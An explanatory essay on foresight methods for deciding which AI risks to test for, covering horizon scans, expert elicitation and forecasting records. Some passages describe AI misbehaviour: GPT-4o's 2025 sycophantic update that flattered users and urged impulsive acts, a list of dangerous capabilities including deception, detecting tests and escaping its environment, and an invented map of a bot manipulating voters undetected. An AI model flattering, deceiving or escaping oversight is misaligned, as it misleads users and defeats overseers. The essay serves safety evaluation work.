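# Foresight methods for anticipating AI risks before tests for them exist

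## What foresight adds to safety evaluation

Foresight is structured work to identify the harms a technology might cause before they occur. In AI safety, it is mainly used to decide what to test for. AI developers test their models for safety before and after release, and governments rely on the results, but a test normally starts from a harm that somebody has already thought of. Foresight methods are deliberate ways to identify such harms early enough to build the tests. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), which describes how Google DeepMind tests its own systems, puts foresight before every other step.

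### What a test can find

An evaluation is an empirical test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a directed evaluation as one in which someone selects a risk, turns it into something observable and measures that. The result then needs a standard to compare it with, such as "safe enough". For example, testers show an image-reading model a photograph of a person and ask what level of education that person has. A photograph normally doesn't show this, so a model that answers is going by appearance, and its answers can expose stereotypes. Testers can check for this because someone already suspected the problem. A model could pass the same test and still be able to help someone make a pathogen, which the test would not detect.

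Testers can also probe a model without a specific risk in mind, and Rauh and colleagues note that this can uncover new kinds of harm. So only directed tests are strictly unable to reveal a risk nobody has named. But open-ended probing can still miss a lot. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers discovered that getting it to reason step by step could significantly improve its performance. Probing a model in isolation also misses harms that appear only after long use or when a great many people use the system.

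How much foresight matters depends on the kind of risk. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes established risks, which have observed instances of harm, from emerging risks, which people anticipate from the capabilities AI systems will foreseeably have. Weidinger and colleagues give child safety, biased portrayals of social groups and loss of privacy as examples of established harms, and AI-assisted production of bioweapons as an emerging risk. Testers can start from the record of established harms, but emerging risks have little or no record, so testers must rely almost entirely on foresight.

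A familiar harm can reappear in a form that no existing test covers. The caption "these smell bad" is harmless under a picture of a skunk but may be harassment under a picture of a group of people. A test that checks only the text or only the image would miss the problem.

### Where the tests were missing

To find out how well existing tests covered the known risks, Rauh and colleagues collected more than 200 safety evaluations that researchers had run on generative AI systems and published between January 2018 and 15 December 2023. Only four tested audio output. None tested video, although researchers were steadily improving video generation at the time. Coverage was especially thin for human autonomy, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Even the risks with many evaluations were covered narrowly. Of 95 evaluations of toxic content and unfair portrayals of groups, 23% measured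 bias by whether a model links certain jobs with men or women. Age, religion, disability and nationality got much less attention. These figures cover English-language work up to the end of 2023 and exclude three years of newer tests.

Researchers built Winogender and Winobias, two of the best-known job-and-gender tests, to study how language systems work out whom a pronoun refers to. Other teams then reused them as general measures of social bias, and OpenAI applied the same basic framework to images when it assessed its image generator DALL-E 2. People seem to have used these tests because they already existed, not because anyone had concluded that gender and occupation were the most important forms of bias to measure. Rauh and colleagues explain the dominance of text in much the same way, saying that text models spread first and people built tests for the models they had.

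A lack of foresight doesn't explain the whole gap, because researchers had already anticipated significant risks in audio, images and video. For instance, it was well documented that speech recognition works better for some dialects than for others. This made a similar bias in generated speech easy to predict, but there was no tool for measuring it in generative systems. Foresight is necessary, but someone with a budget also has to act on the risks it identifies.

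### Google DeepMind's account

Weidinger and colleagues published their report in April 2024, drawing mostly on the testing of Gemini, Google DeepMind's family of AI models. They describe the first step of safety evaluation as identifying potential risks and then prioritising what to measure. This step draws on foresight about harms the company expects and on monitoring of incidents involving AI systems already in use. Monitoring lets the company check whether the expected harms are occurring, and in what form, and revise its expectations.

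By their account, foresight works best in interdisciplinary teams, because it needs people who understand what is technically new about a system and people who understand how a technology goes wrong once institutions and individuals start using it. Before the launch of Gemini, these teams drew on impact assessments of models still in development and on published research mapping the risks of large generative models, including the 2023 papers on sociotechnical evaluation and on extreme risks. Some of the longer-term work starts from harms already observed and traces their causes, such as the historical reasons why AI systems perform worse for marginalised groups.

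Two internal bodies also shape the agenda. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, reviews the company's work on ethical and safety grounds. The AGI Safety Council deals with extreme risks (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks). Both can steer research towards a gap and ask for work on it.

Policy partly determines which risks developers prioritise. Google DeepMind wrote rules for its Gemini Ultra model that focused on child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy, fairness and harassment, and tested the model against them. Voluntary commitments to the White House also influenced its priorities, as did experience with earlier releases, which suggested that users would ask about medicine, jobs and current affairs. Most of these priorities concern established harms. The company covers the most severe emerging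 harms in a separate document, its Frontier Safety Framework.

The report contains one clear case of a review that led to a test. Reviewers of early multimodal models, which handle images, audio or video as well as text, saw that the company lacked good ways to measure discriminatory bias across different combinations of input and output. Teams then adopted the best published tests and developed new ones for models that turn images or video into text. The process worked, but this was a fairly easy case because bias was already an established harm and the reviewers had an actual model to examine. It shows that a review can anticipate a known harm in a new format. Finding a harm that no one has seen in any format is much harder, and the report gives no comparable example of that.

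The report also leaves out most of what another organisation would need to copy the approach. It doesn't specify which sources to watch, how often to check them, or how to sift them. It gives no protocol for eliciting judgements from experts, or for combining them when, for example, a biologist is alarmed and an engineer isn't. It also includes no measure of whether foresight worked, which would require at least a dated list of the risks the teams named and a later check of which ones materialised and which harms the list missed. Some of these omissions are forgivable because the report is presented as a snapshot for a broad audience. But for now, the evidence that foresight helped is the company's own statement that its research "helped inform what we should prioritise".

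### The Collingridge dilemma

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem facing anyone who tries to anticipate harm from a new technology. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but not enough is known about its harmful effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was cars, whose design and use would have been easy to change in 1908, when nobody could have predicted their effect on the air.

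Weidinger and colleagues answer the dilemma by testing at several stages:

- During training, a bad result can still change the model. The difficulty is that testers need a measurement, taken from an unfinished model, that says something about harm to people months later.
- Before release, separate "assurance" tests use prompts that the development team has never seen, and their results inform the decision to launch.
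- After release, the company can measure actual harm and unexpected interactions with products and users. Gradual launches, trusted testers and checks before entry into a new country or language keep the early mistakes smaller.

This is sensible, but it only partly resolves the dilemma. The earliest tests can change the most, but they also depend most on someone's guess about which early signal matters. If that guess is wrong, the tests measure the wrong thing, however precise they are.

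Collingridge instead wanted decision-makers to keep several technical options open and to prefer technologies that tolerate error, so that mistakes could be corrected at little expense. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Their complaint partly applies here, because extra testing provides knowledge, but control also requires that someone can act on a bad result. Shevlane and colleagues come closer to Collingridge when they advise developers to avoid firm promises to customers and investors about release dates, and to line up other uses for their computers in case a training run has to stop.

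The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that four decades of experience refute the most pessimistic form of the dilemma. Industrial countries have cut pollution and made flying very safe. The easier cases include new technologies that cause harm through familiar mechanisms. Even a radically new factory, for example, emits substances whose behaviour chemists already understand. The hard cases include risks with newly identified causes, risks that depend heavily on how people respond, and technologies with diffuse and poorly defined capabilities. General-purpose AI seems to be a hard case on all three counts. Testers have a fairly good understanding of what causes some of its established harms, such as leaks of private data, but the dilemma applies almost fully to its emerging harms.

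### Lists of dangers, and what they miss

Weidinger and colleagues write that evidence will probably show, in time, that people overestimated some risks at first and underestimated others or "missed [them] altogether". This forecast is very likely true, but it could hardly fail, since it names no risk and sets no date.

The 2023 paper on extreme risks is more exposed, and more useful for that reason. Google DeepMind led it, with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research centres. By "extreme" they mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable political disruption. They list nine dangerous capabilities:

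- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
- long-horizon planning
- building other AI systems
- situational awareness, such as knowing whether it is under test
- self-proliferation, which includes escaping its local environment and paying for its own computing power

Developers, they argue, should test whether a model has such capabilities and, separately, whether it is inclined to use them for harm.

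Foresight produces lists like this, with entries concrete enough to build tests on. ARC Evals, then the evaluations team of the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. To test for manipulation, Google DeepMind was developing a game, "Make-me-say", in which the model must get an unsuspecting human partner to say a particular word. These two examples are better evidence than the multimodal bias case that naming an emerging risk can lead to a test for it.

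Shevlane and colleagues list "unknown threat models" among the limits of model evaluation. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by what route and with which capabilities. They write that nobody can anticipate every plausible route to disaster, and that the problem gets worse as models become capable of finding creative routes of their own. They also leave out structural risks, which depend mostly on how AI interacts with society and the economy, because testing a model reveals less about them. So even a good list of capabilities covers only part of what foresight is supposed to look for.

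### Methods for looking ahead

Google DeepMind could draw on existing foresight methods. Foresight analysis dates from the 1950s, when it was used for government planning and business strategy. *Ethical Foresight Analysis* (Floridi and Strait, 2020) surveys six approaches that have since been applied to the ethics of new technology. The oldest is the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds while a facilitator looks for common ground. The survey groups it with prediction markets, where participants bet on outcomes. Technology assessment involves users and other affected groups in the development process. A variant, ethical technology assessment, uses a checklist of nine concerns in a continuing dialogue with developers. Techno-ethical scenarios are stories about how a technology and moral opinion might change each other. ETICA, which the European Commission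 has used, maps several possible futures and ranks the ethical issues in them for policymakers. Anticipatory technology ethics combines several of these methods to examine a technology, the products based on it and how they are used.

Floridi and Strait found mostly practical weaknesses in foresight methods. Good foresight takes time and openness, while technology companies want speed and secrecy, and in Floridi and Strait's opinion no method can fully overcome this conflict. Most of the methods don't specify who inside a company should do the work. One-off exercises tend to fail because the facts change. Google DeepMind's councils and repeated reviews partly address these last two problems. Floridi and Strait compare what the methods cost and who is consulted, but they give no figures for how often any of the methods turned out to be right.

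Three kinds of foresight method are most relevant to AI testing. Horizon scanning systematically collects and sifts early signs of new issues. Expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to get judgements from experts, often as probabilities, and combine them. Scenario work describes a chain of events from a model's capability to a specific harm. Developers can use that chain to set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they must assess a model more closely or add safeguards.

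Some of this is now part of EU regulation. The EU Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission lists Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. That chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires providers of the most advanced models to first identify systemic risks, then analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable and reduce them if they are not. The EU's AI Office can request documents, run its own evaluations and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting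 AI models under the microscope* (2026).

In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wrote that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few and always facing urgent deadlines, so it was "nobody's job to scan what is happening at the frontier". They asked the Commission to set up a foresight unit.

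## Horizon scanning for risks nobody is testing for

A foresight unit of the kind those experts wanted would probably start with a horizon scan, which produces a short list of issues worth preparing for. Conservation scientists began running yearly scans for new threats to wildlife in 2009, and much of the practical guidance on scanning comes from them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge has helped run similar scans on bioengineering and public health. CSER distinguishes scanning, which explores what might emerge, from forecasting, which predicts how things will turn out. Some scans look for issues that nobody has listed yet, and others monitor a known issue for further evidence.

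### How a scan works

Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, describe the version that conservation scientists use:

1. **Set the scope.** The organisers settle the question, how far ahead to look, which part of the world matters and who will use the result. The US Forest Service began with "natural resources and the environment", found in a pilot that this was far too broad, and cut it down to forests. The scanners come away with a clear brief.
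2. **Collect signals.** About 25 experts spend several months reading papers, reports and websites and going to conferences. Each then submits two to five short summaries anonymously, which gives the facilitator somewhere between 50 and 125 issues.
3. **Score.** Everyone scores the whole list anonymously for a combination of novelty, plausibility and potential impact. About twice as many issues go forward as the final list will hold, so about 30.
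4. **Cross-check.** Each participant researches about five issues that other people submitted, looking for evidence for and against. The organisers usually choose people from outside the subject, in the hope that they have fewer preconceptions.
5. **Discuss.** A workshop goes through the shortlist, still without names attached. One thing it has to decide is whether an issue is really new or an old one repackaged.
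6. **Re-score and publish.** Everyone scores again, alone, and the top 15 issues appear in a journal.

Anonymity is meant to help people judge the idea and not its author. CSER warns that a well-run scan can still lead to groupthink, and suggests secretly asking a few participants to argue against the emerging consensus.

Finding novel issues seems to be the hardest part of horizon scanning. Wintle and colleagues report that participants drift towards important but well-known issues, even when the organisers have asked for new ones. Their remedy is to ask each participant whether they have heard of an issue, and to drop the familiar ones. Averaging the scores can also exclude risks that the scan is meant to find, because only a few participants may understand them. If five of 25 people give an issue 9 out of 10 and the other twenty give it 2, its average is 3.4, and it ranks below an issue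 that everyone rates 5. Wintle and colleagues suggest measuring how far the scorers agree, which would at least alert the organisers when an average hides disagreement.

There is some evidence that scans work. Sutherland and others reviewed the 15 topics from the 2009 scan about nine years later. Five of them, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had clearly grown in importance. Six had developed moderately, three hadn't emerged, and one had had little effect. In a small survey of global conservation organisations in 2010, 77% had not heard of microplastics, so the scan had identified the issue before most of the people who would need to act knew about it. That is a good record for a single scan, but nobody has checked which important issues it missed, and missed issues are the main worry for AI.

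### Artificial canaries

A short list helps an organisation decide which risks to worry about, but not when to start. To help with timing, *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes watching for milestones in AI research that suggest a bigger development is coming. These milestones are named after the canaries that coal miners used as an early warning of bad air.

The organisers first pick an event that concerns them, then interview or survey experts to identify the milestones between today's systems and that event. They should ask each expert only about what that expert knows. A machine-learning researcher may have no special insight into the distant future but can say where current methods fail, and each failure becomes a milestone. The experts then map the milestones, drawing an arrow from A to B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. The canaries are the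 milestones with many outgoing arrows, plus any bottleneck that lies on every route to something important.

One of Cremer and Whittlestone's illustrations concerns chatbots that manipulate voters. They suggest interviewing people who run online political campaigns, who might report that targets stop replying once they realise they are talking to a bot. Here is a simplified, invented map along those lines:

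| | Milestone | Arrows to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detects a user's mood from text | B, C, D |
| B | Matches its tone to that mood | E |
| C | Notices when the user is getting suspicious | E |
| D | Picks the argument most likely to move this user | E |
| E | Keeps users talking for weeks without giving itself away | F |
| F | The event: sways voters cheaply and on a large scale | – |

A is a canary because it has three outgoing arrows and no other node has more than one. E is also a canary, because every route to F goes through it. Progress on A gives an early warning, but B, C and D might still turn out to be hard. Progress on E leaves much less time to respond, but few obstacles to F remain by then. A safety team could sensibly start building a test for E as soon as A arrives.

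The result depends heavily on which arrows the diagram includes. If one expert points out that a bot could sway voters with thousands of short posts and no conversation, the diagram needs a new arrow directly from D to F, and E is no longer a bottleneck.

Cremer and Whittlestone didn't run the full method themselves. Their second illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult at economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from interviews with 25 experts but drew the map on their own, and they call it far from definitive. One candidate canary was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it, which they thought would make continual learning and several other abilities possible. They would rather watch a few false canaries than miss a real one. They also accept that a good map of what is holding AI back could help people who want to speed it up.

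The method can't discover a risk nobody has thought of, because someone has to choose the event in advance. It also assumes a gap between one milestone and the next, which looks less plausible now than it did in 2021. Large language models seem to pick up many language skills from the same training, so A to E could all arrive in one release.

### What scans of AI have found

The MIT AI Risk Repository compiles risks that others have already identified. For *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) screened 17,288 articles and asked experts to suggest more, ending up with 74 documents that each classify AI risks. They extracted 1,725 risks from these documents and sorted 1,506 of them into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, overreliance and environmental harm. Most of the rest were too vague to sort or didn't fit their definition of a risk.

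Coverage is uneven, which is the most useful result for someone deciding what to test. The average document covers only 8 of the 24 subdomains. Risks from AI systems interacting with each other appear in 7% of the documents, which looks like a serious gap now that AI agents often work together. The welfare of AI systems appears in 3%.

The MIT AI Risk Repository includes only risks that someone has already published. Slattery and colleagues also left out documents in languages other than English and those about a single sector or a single type of risk. The list is in no order of importance and gives neither the likelihood nor the severity of a risk, so a company that can afford ten new tests can't choose them from the list on its own. A separate Delphi study has asked experts to rank the risks. According to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the list grew from about 770 entries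 in August 2024 to more than 1,700 in December 2025. It grew because the team added more frameworks, which often describe the same risk in different words, so the number of entries doesn't measure how dangerous AI is.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, did more sorting. Its Expert Group on AI Futures identified and prioritised over 100 possible benefits, risks and policy imperatives in its first year, according to OECD (2024) minutes. *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives*, published in November 2024, lists ten of each, few enough for a busy minister to read. However, it would give a tester few new leads, because the ten risks include sophisticated cyberattacks, disinformation, concentration of power and worsening inequality, all of which were familiar by 2024. This may be the drift that Wintle and colleagues describe,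 or the group may have wanted the most important risks rather than the newest.

Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, tried to widen the search by having AI imagine the consequences of four products. They used the Futures Wheel, a brainstorming method that starts with a product at the centre and repeatedly asks, "If this occurs, then what happens next?" Six copies of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, each completed three rounds with a one-word attitude to AI, such as "alarmed" or "enthusiastic". In the last round, the researchers asked for systemic consequences, meaning effects on society at large, using a definition adapted from the EU Code of Practice. The products were a companion chatbot, a talking toy, a "griefbot" that imitates a dead relative, and an app, so far only a concept, that matches people seeking to end their lives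 with providers.

The researchers ran this 30 times for each product. After filtering out benefits and duplicates, they got between 27 and 47 risks per run on average. They also had 42 experts and 42 laypeople do the exercise, some of them with AI help. Without AI help, the experts listed 7 to 17 risks per product and the laypeople 14 to 20. Other experts judged 93% of the risks the AI listed to be systemic. For the unaided humans, the share was mostly between 12% and 43%, although it reached 100% for the experts on the assisted-death app.

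These figures probably overstate how well the AI did. The model was prompted for society-wide consequences and, for a soft toy, it predicted that "trust in educational institutions collapses widely". Seven senior specialists were stricter than the other raters and accepted about 75% of the AI's risks as systemic. They rejected some as too vague or as true of any AI product. Raters also thought the risks humans proposed were more likely and more severe, although less novel. All these results measure how convincing a risk sounds, since nobody can yet check which ones will happen.

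The specialists added 19 risks that the AI had missed. One concerned what would happen if a child told the toy that someone was harming them, and whether the school or the police would hear about it. A tester could start writing a test for that straight away, but not for collapsing trust in education. The AI produced no environmental risks, and the number of new ideas levelled off after about 20 runs, so more runs wouldn't have helped much. Fröhling and colleagues concede that a language model mostly produces "reconfigurations of what has already been anticipated". It seems useful for drafting the long list, as long as people who know the setting then add to it and cut it down.

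### Catching what a scan misses

Incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems causing harm or coming close to it, can reveal harms that nobody imagined. Two of the frameworks that the MIT team added in December 2025 came from such records, one from 499 incidents with generative AI and the other from 135 with chatbots. Participants in the OECD group also suggested using the OECD's own tracker of incidents and hazards to spot early signs of trouble. But the harm has often already happened by the time it is recorded, and someone has to recognise and report it. People may never recognise slow harms, such as growing emotional dependence on a chatbot, as incidents.

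Developers can also watch how people use a system. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen less of only a year earlier. A list of dangerous capabilities would be unlikely to include this, because the change was in users' behavior.

Before release, the nearest equivalent to horizon scanning is testing without a fixed hypothesis. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model, which they call "vibe checks". These checks suit the pace of AI much better than a scan that takes months. OpenAI, for example, made five major updates to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, in about a year. But vibe checks produce impressions, and it is hard to know how much weight to give an impression when the measurements look fine.

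### When a warning doesn't become a test

Horizon scanning needs somebody ready to act on what it finds. The Australian government uses a system called IBIS, which searches news, research and social media for signs of animal and plant disease. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further research showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment abroad, and Australia changed its rules so that all used equipment is decontaminated on arrival. This most likely worked because a government department was already waiting for such reports and had the power to respond.

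AI developers often have no arrangement for horizon scanning. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that most organisations don't even list the possible misuses of their systems systematically. A company can also know about a risk and still have no test for it. When OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it had already discussed the risk of sycophancy internally but had no deployment evaluation that tracked it.

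On 24 and 25 April, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had foreseen the risk. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's written rules for its models explicitly discouraged it. OpenAI had time to build a test for sycophancy but had none in place before the launch. Its researchers were working on related problems, including emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

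The hands-on testers came close to catching the sycophancy. They didn't flag it by name, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model "felt" slightly off. The standard tests gave good results, though, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the update. The trial was a poor guide because people often like a model that agrees with them. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI believes helped cause the problem, so the trial was partly measuring the same preference that had made the model sycophantic.

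Monitoring then worked quickly, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

In its account, published on 2 May, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the user trials looked good. This promise is probably the most important change, because a sycophancy test will catch only sycophancy, and a tester's sense that something is off may well be the first sign of the next unexpected fault. OpenAI made the promise a week after the failure, when it had not yet faced another launch in which user trials looked good but testers had doubts.

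## Asking experts for probabilities, and how accurate they have been

A tester's doubts are hard to weigh against a good trial result unless someone puts a number on them. Expert elicitation can supply numerical estimates, such as how likely a harm is or when a model will be able to do something dangerous. A company can use these estimates to compare concerns, and can check at least some of them later.

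### From Delphi to IDEA

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously in rounds. Between rounds, the organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and each expert may revise their answer. The reasons matter as much as the numbers, since two experts may disagree only because they read the question differently.

Delphi studies often aim for consensus. The IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, doesn't. Its name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tried it on 14 future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, with 76 participants in eight groups:

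1. **Investigate.** Each participant studies the question alone and gives four numbers: a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two bounds.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows the group everyone's estimates anonymously, and the participants question each other's evidence and reasoning.
3. **Estimate.** Each participant gives a second estimate in private and is free to stick with the first.
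4. **Aggregate.** The organisers combine the second estimates arithmetically.

The discussion caught some plain mistakes. When participants estimated how many crown-of-thorns starfish divers would count per two-minute tow at Rib Reef, one corrected their answer from 60 to 0.6, and another realised they had the reef near the wrong town. The true figure was 0.14. Across the questions, pooled estimates were almost always more accurate than individual ones, and discussion improved both.

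Participants choose their own confidence level, so their intervals aren't comparable at first. The organisers rescale them to a common level, usually 80%:

- lower bound = B − (B − L) × S/C
- upper bound = B + (U − B) × S/C

B is the best guess, L and U are the stated bounds, S is the target confidence and C is the expert's own. Suppose an expert guesses that 20% of novices could complete a laboratory task with an AI model's help, gives bounds of 10% and 40%, and is 60% confident in them. If the target confidence is 80%, S/C is 80/60, or 1.33. The lower bound becomes 20 − 10 × 1.33 = 6.7%, and the upper bound 20 + 20 × 1.33 = 46.7%. If the formula gives a negative percentage, the organisers cut the interval off at zero.

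Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they have to state their own confidence, so the method asks for it, even though asking everyone for an 80% interval would be simpler. The straight-line rescaling is crude, but Hemming and colleagues use it mainly so that people can compare intervals during the discussion, and participants can change any result that doesn't match their beliefs.

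The choice of average can matter more than the rescaling. If five experts put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 43%, the mean is 10% but the median, the middle answer, is 2%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends the median for first-round results because it limits the effect of outliers. But as in a horizon scan, the person who gave the outlying answer may be the only one who has noticed something, so it seems best to publish both averages, along with the spread of answers.

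The Brier score measures how accurate a probability forecast was once the outcome is known. For a yes-or-no question it is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's score is the average over many questions. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

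### Turning test results into risk estimates

Researchers have also used IDEA to estimate what test results imply about real-world risk. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts looked at a task from Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and assumed that it was the hardest one a model could solve. They then estimated the chance that a criminal group using that model would successfully develop and deploy malware. Repeating the question with harder tasks links benchmark scores to probabilities of harm.

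Asking experts for probabilities takes a lot of their time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business, has ten risk factors and uses five benchmark tasks. Each expert must therefore give 50 best guesses, each with an interval and written reasons.

*Scalable Delphi* (2026) describes a way around this, using language models as both the experts and the mediator. The organisers can rerun the panel as often as they like and change one input at a time, which they can't do with busy human experts. But panels work by combining people who know different things and make different mistakes, and copies of one model with different personas probably share most of their blind spots.

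### The 272-expert study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method to rank 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

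For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was over the next five years. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

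Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the probability of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimates were for dangerous capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%). With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: those two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

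These numbers are alarming, but Saeri and colleagues warn that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Small changes in the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. The figures are means, and the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so a very worried minority may have raised some of them. Some participants nominated themselves, and they may be more worried about AI risk than their colleagues. Adding the 18 probabilities together would be a mistake, since one disaster could fall under several of the risks.

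The top five risks in the ranking are practically tied, with mean severity scores from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. The top categories also overlap, because a model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". The study can help a company distinguish the highest-ranked risks from the lowest, but not choose between first and fourth place.

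The study also could not discover new risks, because the organisers fixed the list before the first round. Even a listed risk can be overlooked if it doesn't fit the scale. The welfare of AI systems was on the list, but the severity scale covered only harm to people, property, institutions and the environment. Experts struggled to rate it, and Saeri and colleagues caution against taking its low score to mean that the experts thought it unimportant.

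### Why two surveys can't easily be compared

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a standing panel that includes AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Its report, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), found that the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%.

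It is tempting to set the 62% beside the Delphi study's 21.5%, but the questions were very different:

| | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| What they asked about | Harm from each of 24 risks | A harm event from any AI risk |
| Deaths required | More than 1 million | At least 50 |
| Or financial damage | More than $100 billion | At least $100 billion |
| Or other harm | Civilisation-scale damage, such as to democracy | Not counted |
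| Deadline | September 2030 | End of 2050 |
| Average | Mean | Median |

A rough adjustment for the deadline makes the gap more puzzling. The institute's experts thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is a one-in-four chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by a quarter gives about 16%, though this is only approximate because the product of two medians needn't be the median of anything. So the institute's experts gave about 16% to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths, while the Delphi experts gave over 20% to a catastrophe from a single category of risk, with a death threshold 20,000 times higher. The Delphi experts may have been thinking of financial losses that add up over five years, or of damage to democracy, or they may simply have been more worried, but the published figures don't show which.

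Changing the threshold greatly changes the estimates, even within one panel. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity, the institute's median expert gave a probability of 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. Saeri and colleagues call their results broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". This standard is loose, since 2% and 20% would count as consistent.

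Whether a forecast counts as correct can also depend on its wording. The institute's panel gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released both models.

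### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions and tried to change each other's minds. By September 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

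Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across that result and three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Scored as yes-or-no forecasts, these give Brier scores of about 0.82 and 0.58, both far worse than always answering 50%. This is a harsh test, though, because all four questions turned out the same way. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and they were too optimistic about progress on green hydrogen and carbon capture.

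Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat the second rule. The simple rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. Even so, a company deciding when it will need a test should probably start by extending the current trend, then ask experts why the trend might not continue.

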